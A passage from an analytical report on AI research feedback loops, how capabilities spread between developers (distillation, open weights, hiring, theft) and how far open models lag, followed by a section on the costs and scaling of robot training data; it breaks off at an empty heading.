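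It also assumes that better chips are available immediately. If each improvement took two years to reach a data centre, research would follow the slowing path for the first two years. Progress would still accelerate eventually, because a fixed delay doesn't change the condition that the two values add up to more than 1. But capability couldn't reach infinity in finite time, for the reason Ord gives, because each trip round the hardware loop would take at least two years.

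### Feedback through the whole economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research and compute. In their model, growth keeps getting faster only if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, though no single loop has to be strong enough alone.

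In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that the condition for explosive growth depends on labour's present share of income, how quickly research in each sector gets harder, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. Using historical estimates for the first two, they find that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, and that automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

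The effect rises steeply near the threshold because each gain feeds back through the loops and produces further gains. If each unit of extra growth leads to half a unit more, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2. If it leads to 0.9 units more, the total is 10. Once it leads to a full unit more, the sum has no limit. This simplifies the model, but it explains why a small increase in automation can matter so much when the loops are already strong.

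Automating a task in chip research does far more to bring about explosive growth than automating a task in the production of final goods, because chip research has suffered relatively little from diminishing returns. The difference is about tenfold in the column and about fivefold in the working paper.

In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output reaches infinity within six years. This is a much weaker claim than the software-only hypothesis, since new chips and the rest of the economy contribute to the acceleration. The simulation also suggests that hardware could begin to help before companies had fully automated chip factories.

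The low thresholds come from a model that generously sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly 1, which rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. With a lower elasticity, the growth from AI workers trails off. Davidson and colleagues believe that such bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The outcome then depends on how fast AI can learn those tasks, which the 13% figure doesn't measure.

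Crossing the threshold doesn't mean that growth soon becomes extreme either. If the loops are barely strong enough to cross it, output may take many decades to diverge. The six-year result assumes fully automated software research and no bottlenecks, so it is best taken as an illustration of how strongly the loops can reinforce each other.

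## How software advances reach other developers, and at what cost

A company may run thousands of experiments to find a better training method, but a rival that learns of the method may need only a few new lines of code to use it. If a software-only singularity began at one company, its effect on other developers would depend on how quickly they got the improvements, what they had to pay and whether they had enough chips to use them.

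### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the leader's advantage

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the biggest spenders as well.

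By one estimate of recent progress, training software becomes six times as efficient each year. If that rate continued and every developer got the gains immediately, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in a year. A leader that still spent $100 million would get six times as much effective compute as it does today.

| Years from now | Cost of today's $100 million capability | Effective compute for $100 million | Effective compute for $10 million |
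|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | $17 million | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | $2.8 million | 36 | 3.6 |
| 3 | $0.5 million | 216 | 21.6 |

The developer with $10 million reaches the leader's starting level of effective compute after about 15 months, but always has a tenth of the leader's current level. The delay would be 25 months if efficiency grew threefold a year, and 12 months if it grew tenfold. Faster software progress therefore shortens the delay without reducing the leader's tenfold advantage.

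A leading developer's advantage matters less once extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate program is worth little and smaller developers can catch up. But in financial trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than an opponent can bring most of the reward. Leaders also raise their budgets. AI companies' spending on compute rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors accounted for most of the increase.

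Developers don't all get efficiency gains at the same time. Some gains spread through knowledge of how to train a model, and others through the finished model or its outputs.

### Copying methods

#### Papers

A paper makes a method available to everyone for free the day it is published. Developers who use it still have to pay for training and work out anything the paper omits. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic reported that it could get the same performance for a tenth of the price, though cheaper computing may account for part of that saving.

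Leading companies publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Developers of open models still publish a lot, and their larger rivals read it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that companies with plenty of compute can copy those with little as easily as the reverse.

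#### Staff who change employers

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which ideas failed and how to keep a large training run stable. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought that efficiency improvements at leading companies spread mainly this way. The new employer can benefit within weeks, for the cost of a salary.

The richest companies can usually pay researchers more. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. Some researchers move to companies with less compute, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but many go from universities to the largest companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there.

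Meta's heavy recruiting for its Superintelligence Labs was a test of how much hiring can achieve. In April 2026, its Muse Spark model scored 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, one point below OpenAI's month-old GPT-5.4. Meta also had far more chips than most companies trying to catch up, so the score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new staff.

#### Independent rediscovery

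Developers can sometimes reconstruct an advance after learning only that it works. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, it described the design only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. Training it took 64 chips four weeks, or about 43,000 chip-hours, perhaps half the compute of AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, scoring about 80% on a standard measure of structural similarity, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

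Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI announced the first one, o1, several companies produced their own within months. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, while Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

At the rough price of $1.50 per chip-hour used earlier for Grok 4, R1's training would have cost about $4 million, excluding salaries, failed runs, experiments and the computing needed to serve users. If final training runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's research compute would have cost $18 million to $34 million. Neither estimate includes what OpenAI spent to discover that the approach worked.

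Copying has not replaced research at MiniMax and Z.ai, since most of their research compute still goes to work other than final training runs. Using a copied method also requires a new training run, which may take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

### Copying models

#### Open weights

An open-weight release gives other developers a finished model, and the original developer can't take it back. Moonshot, a Chinese company, began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined benchmark score, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

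Downloading an open-weight model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips. Britain's AI Security Institute compared running costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At the developers' advertised prices, a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also less capable than Opus.

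An open model's weights don't show how to train the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A rival could use an open model as an automated researcher straight away, but would still have to work out how to improve it.

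#### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy abilities from another developer's model without having its weights or knowing its training method. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). MiniMax allegedly held at least 10 million of these exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates could have produced 100 billion tokens of training data.

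Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro. At those prices, 100 billion tokens would cost between $400,000 (if all were input) and $2 million (if all were output), which is little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into several smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

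| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 lost most of R1's ability in mathematics and science, so distillation can shrink a leading model only so far. Distilled models can also do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. And imitation probably isn't enough to teach a model to reason in many different settings, which usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning on the model itself.

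Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

#### Theft

A thief who copied a model's weights would avoid the entire cost of developing it. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about seven hours. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and could not easily build a successor without also stealing the training code and data.

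As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a rival stealing a leading model's weights. Pilz and colleagues consider such theft a serious possibility for governments and other well-resourced attackers, but nobody outside the companies and security services can say how often it has been tried or what it would cost.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models provide the best public evidence of how fast capabilities spread. The usual measure is how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best current open model.

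Estimates of how far open models lag behind the leading models use different tests. Epoch AI uses its own capabilities index, and its *Open-weight models* also reports a separate index for cybersecurity. Mozilla uses METR's time horizon, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own suite of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. The most recent figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts how many days open models took to reach earlier leading scores.

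| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR's time horizon | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's open model, Ergo | 177 days |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
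| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

#### Why the measures differ

Part of the difference is statistical. For its four-month figure, Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up if the closed model isn't significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

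The gap also depends on the date of the comparison. It is smallest just after a strong open release and grows by a day every day until the next one. Epoch AI reduces this effect by averaging over five months, whereas Raschka's figures are for 3 December, six weeks after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The gap also depends on the skill being tested. AISI found a gap of four months on short cybersecurity tasks and nearly seven months on a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The simulated attack requires planning as well as technical skill. AISI had fewer exercises of this kind and considers them weaker evidence.

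Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows this difference between skills. When it was released in July, it rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest leading models at hacking. Its general scores therefore don't show that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was wrong when he said in May, ten weeks before the release, that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

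#### What the measures miss

Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, which would explain why the gap is about four months longer on private questions. Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low for this reason. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more reliable and useful than open models with similar benchmark scores.

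Tuning to benchmarks can't explain all the progress, though. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly, whereas R1 did almost no economically valuable work in early 2025.

Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a four-month lag behind its public models is a seven-month lag behind its best one. This matters especially for a software-only singularity, because the models doing the research would be internal.

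The lag also doesn't show how long an open developer will take to reach today's best model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) calls the usual measure backward-looking and contrasts it with this forward-looking one, which requires a forecast. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't indicate when an open model would reach that score.

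#### What a short lag implies about copying

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, nearly matching GPT-5's score of 150 from less than six months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

If software becomes six times as efficient each year, ordinary progress would explain a saving of only about 2.3 times over the period in question, leaving a factor of about five unexplained. Distillation could account for all of that factor, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its benefits. But some of it may instead come from tuning to benchmarks, clever work at Moonshot or inefficiency at OpenAI, and the public figures don't show how much each contributed.

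### What widens and narrows the gap

#### Secrecy and scale

Companies guard information about their algorithms, as Anthropic did when it withheld METR's estimates of its algorithmic progress. Secrecy delays copying but works less well against distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

Scale-dependent improvements favour the leader even when everyone knows about them. In the earlier example, the gain from a better design grows with the fourth root of training compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore gets a gain only 56% as large, and could fall further behind even after copying the design perfectly.

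#### Limits on distillation

In October 2026, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", a feature that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the company also strengthened the separation between its models.

These defences may already be having an effect. Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release was delayed. An anonymous source told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If so, distillation had been an important part of Z.ai's method.

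Developers are also finding new and increasingly sophisticated ways to use rivals' outputs, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A company can block distillation by not offering a model to the public, but then it earns nothing from selling access.

Distillation may also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. Distillation could have this effect if the original model refused to help with hacking and so produced few examples to learn from, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

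#### Chip rules

Chinese developers had got around American export controls by renting Nvidia chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres that supply them with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes this rule and the American companies' action against distillation as a simultaneous attack on two methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

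Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter. Suppose each new Moonshot model starts three months behind the leaders. With six months between releases, the lag grows to nine months before the next model arrives and averages six months. With a year between releases, it grows to 15 months and averages nine. The average could rise further, because with less compute each new model might also start further behind.

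A chip shortage also encourages developers to use chips more efficiently. Z.ai responded to its delay by releasing GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Chinese companies may smuggle chips, find other places to rent them or eventually make enough of their own. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer term.

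#### Enough chips to use a model

Developers can gain the same capabilities without gaining equal power to use them. According to Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within about a year. But even one copy of a model may be enough to do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

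Automated research needs far more copies of the model. OpenAI's inference compute could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, by the rough estimate given earlier. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the compute could run two million. Each company would have far more researchers than it employs today, but the smaller one would also have fewer chips for experiments.

#### Whether developers keep releasing weights

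How far open models lag depends partly on which companies choose to release their weights. Alibaba keeps its strongest models closed, and Meta, once a leading advocate of open models, has moved towards closed ones. Baidu, by contrast, adopted open weights after DeepSeek's success with R1. Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight companies will run into funding problems, which would affect their models three to nine months later. If these companies stopped releasing weights, open models would fall further behind, even if closed developers stayed just as close to the leaders.

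### Whether a leader could outrun diffusion

If open models stay a fixed number of months behind closed models, the gap in capability grows as progress speeds up. The length of task that models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months for the lag means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks 21 times as long.

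The two feedback loops calculated earlier show how much depends on *r*. Suppose a second company has as many chips as the leader and starts automated research three months later, without copying anything.

| Returns to research effort | Leader's software advantage when the second company starts | Advantage about 17 months after the leader started |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.39 | 1.6 times | 15 times |
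| *r* = 0.8 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |

In the accelerating case, the second company is still only three months behind, but the leader has made almost four doublings in that time. In the other case, the leader's advantage shrinks even without diffusion. A leader can therefore pull far ahead only if the loop is strong enough to accelerate, and even then the second company catches up once the leader reaches the limits of its software. The advantage might still have permanent effects if the leader used those months to gain something that rivals couldn't undo. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

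#### The case that diffusion would be too slow

A leading developer in the middle of such an acceleration would have good reasons to keep its best models private. It could use all its chips for research and deny rivals any outputs to distil. Rivals would also learn less by hiring its staff, because the AI systems doing research can't change employers and the remaining human staff might not fully understand the methods.

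Rivals would then have to rely on theft or rediscovery. If the leader's software doubled every two weeks, a rival that copied a method and trained for three months would finish about 6.5 doublings behind, a factor of roughly 90. A rival with fewer chips would be at a further disadvantage. With λ at the more usual value of 0.6, a tenth of the research labour makes progress a quarter as fast. Epoch AI says automated research could widen the gap between companies even if their shares of compute stayed the same.

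#### The case that diffusion would keep up

Rivals would be automating their research too. A follower's AI researchers could read every public clue, test many possible explanations at once and shorten the training run needed to use what they found. Looking for a method is much less risky once it is known to exist, so automation could speed up copying more than discovery.

The leader would probably have close competitors at the start, too. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot were within five points of Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Several of these companies have large stocks of chips. The leader would also need money for staff, electricity and rented computing, which would give it a reason to keep selling access to strong models. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power,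 but they don't predict that capabilities would spread fast enough to do so.

The existing data show no clear sign that leaders are pulling away. Despite the recent speed-up at Anthropic, AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from 3 months to 4. Mozilla finds that the length of METR tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

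These figures mostly predate the new limits on chips and distillation. AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. The figures cover only public models, so a company that kept its strongest models for its own research could get further ahead of other developers for months before any of these measures changed.

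## Collecting the data that robots learn from

Roboticists call the program that controls a learning robot its policy. Many times a minute, a policy takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and often a written instruction, and outputs the next movements. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a common way to train one. A person operates the robot to perform a task while a computer records everything. The developer then shows the policy one moment of the recording and adjusts its parameters so that its predicted movements come closer to what the robot did next.

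The internet has very few such recordings. A cooking video shows a cook's hands chopping onions, but not how hard they grip the knife or which motor commands would make a robot arm do the same. Language-model developers could start from existing text, but robot developers have to produce most of their data.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (*Science Robotics*), Goldberg (2025) estimated the size of the shortage of robot training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings.

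At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour, or 175 million in a year of nonstop reading. Potter puts the training data of the biggest models at tens of trillions of tokens. Reading 20 trillion would take about 114,000 years, or a billion hours. Reading GPT-3's 300 billion would take only 1,700 years, or 15 million hours, so the size of the gap between robot and language data depends heavily on which language model is used for the comparison.

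Goldberg observed that at the rate data was then being collected, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. Collection is now much faster. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, growing by 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years to collect. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of human video in two years, plus 1 million hours from robots, according to Gasgoo's *JD.com to Build World's Largest Embodied Intelligence Data Collection Center*. At the rate planned for video alone, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 175 years.

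But most of these hours come from people, while Goldberg was counting video combined with robot motion commands. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026) puts the world's stock of good recordings from real robots at only a few hundred thousand hours.

Reading time is also a strange unit for robot experience. In 虎嗅's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a panel discussion on a Chinese technology site, the robotics developer Peng Pai says that many of the industry's targets are converted from language-model tokens, and that nobody can yet verify or refute the conversions. Peng thinks a robot may learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres of empty road and a lot from one plastic bag at a busy market junction. Many robot policies also start from a vision-language model that can already recognise objects and interpret instructions, so robots don't have to learn everything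 from robot data.

Goldberg agrees that large models will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but disputes the timing. The Robot Report contrasts this view with that of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expect humanoid surgeons and butlers within a few years. The 100,000-year figure can't settle that dispute, but it shows why developers are looking for cheaper sources of data.

### Teleoperation

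In teleoperation, a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. These recordings transfer to the robot better than any other kind of demonstration because they come from the robot that will learn from them. But operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work slow and clumsy.

*AoE* (2026), which proposes a cheaper method, estimates that equipping one operator costs more than $50,000. Output per machine varies a lot. Xiong, in *Data Hunger*, describes a Beijing centre where just over 120 machines produce 15,000 hours of data a month, or about four hours a day each. A JD.com executive said that across the industry in mid-2025, an eight-hour shift yielded only one usable hour (张 (2026), in *时薪45元，“数据零工”来了！数据采集正在走向全民众包*).

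Collecting data in special centres can also limit its variety. Robot makers told Yicai Global that these centres lack the complexity of real factories and that the quality of purchased data is uneven (*China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026).

### Hand-held grippers

Collectors can work without a robot by using hand-held pincers that resemble a robot's gripper. A camera records each task, and software reconstructs the pincers' path. *AoE* puts the cost of the equipment at $300 to $800 per person. Chinese companies pay collectors around 20 yuan ($3) an hour or 200 yuan a day, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*.

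*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of such recordings from homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoor spaces. Describing each movement by hand would have been impractical, so Xiaomi had a vision-language model write the descriptions, which took about two weeks. Better AI can directly speed up this kind of work.

The recordings show how a gripper should move, but not how a particular robot's arm can make those movements. Xiaomi therefore added a second stage of training with about 10,000 hours of data, including 7,200 from its own robots.

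Generalist AI collects training data with low-cost wearable devices. Its dataset had grown to half a million hours by April 2026, and the first stage of training uses no robot data.

### Video of people working

Head-mounted cameras are spreading fastest because people can wear them while doing their ordinary jobs. The journalist 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, describes a garment factory that pays its workers an extra 10 yuan ($1.50) an hour to wear one. A collection platform pays 20 to 45 yuan per usable hour, but renting the equipment costs 19 to 39 yuan a day. JD.com aims to collect 10 million hours by recruiting up to 600,000 people, who would each have to record only about 17 hours.

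Filming training data for robots costs about 100 yuan an hour, and preparing the footage for training adds another 500 to 700, according to an industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). Buyers often specify the lighting, background and movements, and may demand exclusive rights, so a supplier can't spread the cost over several customers.

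*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., NVIDIA, 2026) shows how a robot can learn from such video. Software estimates the camera's motion and the positions of 21 points on the hand, then calculates the joint angles that would put a robot hand in a similar pose. The policy learns to predict these angles and the movement of the wrist. It then trains on 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from robots, recorded on similar tasks with matching cameras, which helps it apply what it has learned to a real robot.

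A lot of this data is becoming free. O’Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that NVIDIA has released a tenth of its million-hour collection. Paxton (2026) reports in *Ep#102* that Lightwheel, a Chinese data company, has published another 100,000 hours. Smaller developers can download these collections as easily as an open-weight model, though NVIDIA has not released its other 900,000 hours.

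Video doesn't record force or touch, and a human wrist can make movements that a robot's can't. Recordings of touch are scarce because good touch sensors are scarce too, and the 虎嗅 panel mentions a collection of just 3,000 hours. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, calls the idea that human video can prepare robots for any environment "very unproven".

### Simulation

A simulator calculates how a virtual robot and its surroundings would move, so a policy can practise without wearing out a machine. The simulator provides exact values for every force and position, and more practice mainly requires more chips. If simulation were good enough, a company could use computing power to generate robot experience, and a software-only feedback loop could improve robots much faster.

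This already works well for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training.

Handling objects is harder because success can depend on small details of contact. Suppose a robot holds a glass weighing 3 newtons between two fingers. If the coefficient of friction in the simulation is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3 newtons (3 divided by twice 0.5). If the real glass is wet and the coefficient is 0.3, each finger must press with at least 5 newtons. A policy that learned in simulation to press with 4 newtons would drop the real glass.

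Developers can vary the friction during training so that the policy learns to grip more cautiously. But real surfaces also bend, stick and slip in ways that are hard to measure. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and calls accurate simulation of handling a grand challenge.

Some companies rely on simulation anyway. The Chinese company Galbot says it trains mainly on simulated data with a little real data, and its robots were working in more than ten Beijing pharmacies by August 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Galbot banks on Sim2Real for expansion* (2025). Pharmacies are fairly orderly, with packages on shelves, so this success may not extend to handling laundry or cables. Simulation is also useful where real-world practice would be dangerous, such as in a nuclear plant.

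### Learning on the job

Robots that do paid work can collect data at little extra cost. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years (about 193,000 hours) of recordings in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. The data fits those robots perfectly, but most of it shows nearly the same task, repeated about every seven seconds.

Goldberg proposes starting with such narrow jobs and moving gradually to related ones. The first robots would combine learned policies with conventional engineering so that the robots are reliable enough to sell. Waymo's self-driving taxis follow this pattern, with people helping remotely when a car meets something unfamiliar. The approach requires a robot that is already useful, so it has worked for sorting and driving before housework. Rest of World describes a humanoid robot sent to a Beijing apartment to collect data. The robot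 took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing, while a human housekeeper did most of the chores.

Failed attempts can also be useful training data. AgiBot's *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) splits a policy into two parts. The first predicts what the scene should look like next, and the second works out which movements would produce that change. The second part can learn from failures because even a missed grasp shows what happens when the motors move in a certain way.

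Trial and error can also make a robot better than the people who taught it. Generalist AI's GEN-1 model can work faster than the people in its demonstrations, and it folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. However, each attempt on a physical robot takes time, and someone may have to put the objects back afterwards.

### What a million hours of teleoperation would cost

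Suppose each machine costs $50,000, lasts three years and runs 16 hours a day for 300 days a year. It would run for 14,400 hours in total and cost about $3.50 an hour. An operator might earn $3 an hour, as gripper collectors do in China, or $25 in a richer country. The table gives the cost of a million usable hours.

| Operator's wage | Half of operating time is usable | One eighth is usable |
|---|---|---|
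| $3 an hour | $13 million | $52 million |
| $25 an hour | $57 million | $228 million |

Finishing within a year would take about 420 machines in the better case and 1,700 in the worse one. Based on its output, the Beijing centre would fall between the two cases, with just under a third of the assumed operating time usable. The totals leave out buildings, repairs, supervision and labelling.

Human video isn't always cheaper. Recordings made without a robot sell for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, according to 易, so a million hours would cost $15 million to $44 million. The same amount of made-to-order footage, at 600 to 800 yuan an hour, would cost $90 million to $120 million, though that price includes processing.

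At the rates in the table, filling Goldberg's entire gap with teleoperation would cost $11 billion to $200 billion. The largest cloud companies are spending several times that on data centres and other equipment in 2026. The work would also take the equivalent of 900,000 to 3.5 million operators for a year, and recruiting, equipping and supervising them would be much slower than copying a program.

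### How performance grows with data

Early research found that robots learn more from varied demonstrations than from repeated ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) taught robots to pour water and put away a computer mouse, using up to 32 objects and 32 settings. Policies trained with 32 objects scored above 0.9 when tested on eight unfamiliar objects, five times each. Performance in new conditions followed a power law in the number of objects and settings, but extra demonstrations with the same objects and settings soon stopped helping.

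Newer studies use thousands of times as much data:

| Study | Data | Hours | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GE-Act 2.0* | Robot demonstrations | 300 to 30,000 | Success on 100 tasks rose from 17% to 44% |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Hand-held grippers | 0 to 20,000 | Success on 4 tasks rose from 26% to 75% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Human video | 1,000 to 20,000 | Average completion of 5 tasks rose from 30% to 71% |

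The percentages aren't comparable across rows, because the tasks and the amount of extra training differ. AgiBot tested its policy in unfamiliar scenes without training it on the specific task, while Zheng and colleagues first trained theirs on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each task. Most of these experiments also used only 10 or 20 trials per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

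The gains are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds about the same amount. In Xiaomi's experiment, the first 2,500 hours raised success from 26% to 53%, while the last 10,000 added only six points. AgiBot's policy gained about 13.5 points for every tenfold increase in data. If that continued, reaching 99% would take about 300 million hours, which isn't far from Goldberg's figure. This is a crude extrapolation from a single model, but it shows how much data developers would need if they relied on data alone to make robots reliable.

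Zheng and colleagues also fitted an equation to the policy's error in predicting human hand movements:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*)

They define *D* as hours of video, but the equation then gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The equation makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, dropping by about 0.002 with each doubling. Even on this reading, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, three times the size of NVIDIA's current collection, so the trend must flatten before then.

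The same method has kept working with more data. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 used more than 400,000 hours of human video, which raised average progress on 72 tasks from 50% to 70%, according to 易. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that the earlier results relied on a robot hand much like a human one. Zheng and colleagues also found gains of over 30 percentage points with a three-fingered hand, but nobody knows how well the method works for hands even less like a human's.

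#### Where more data helps less

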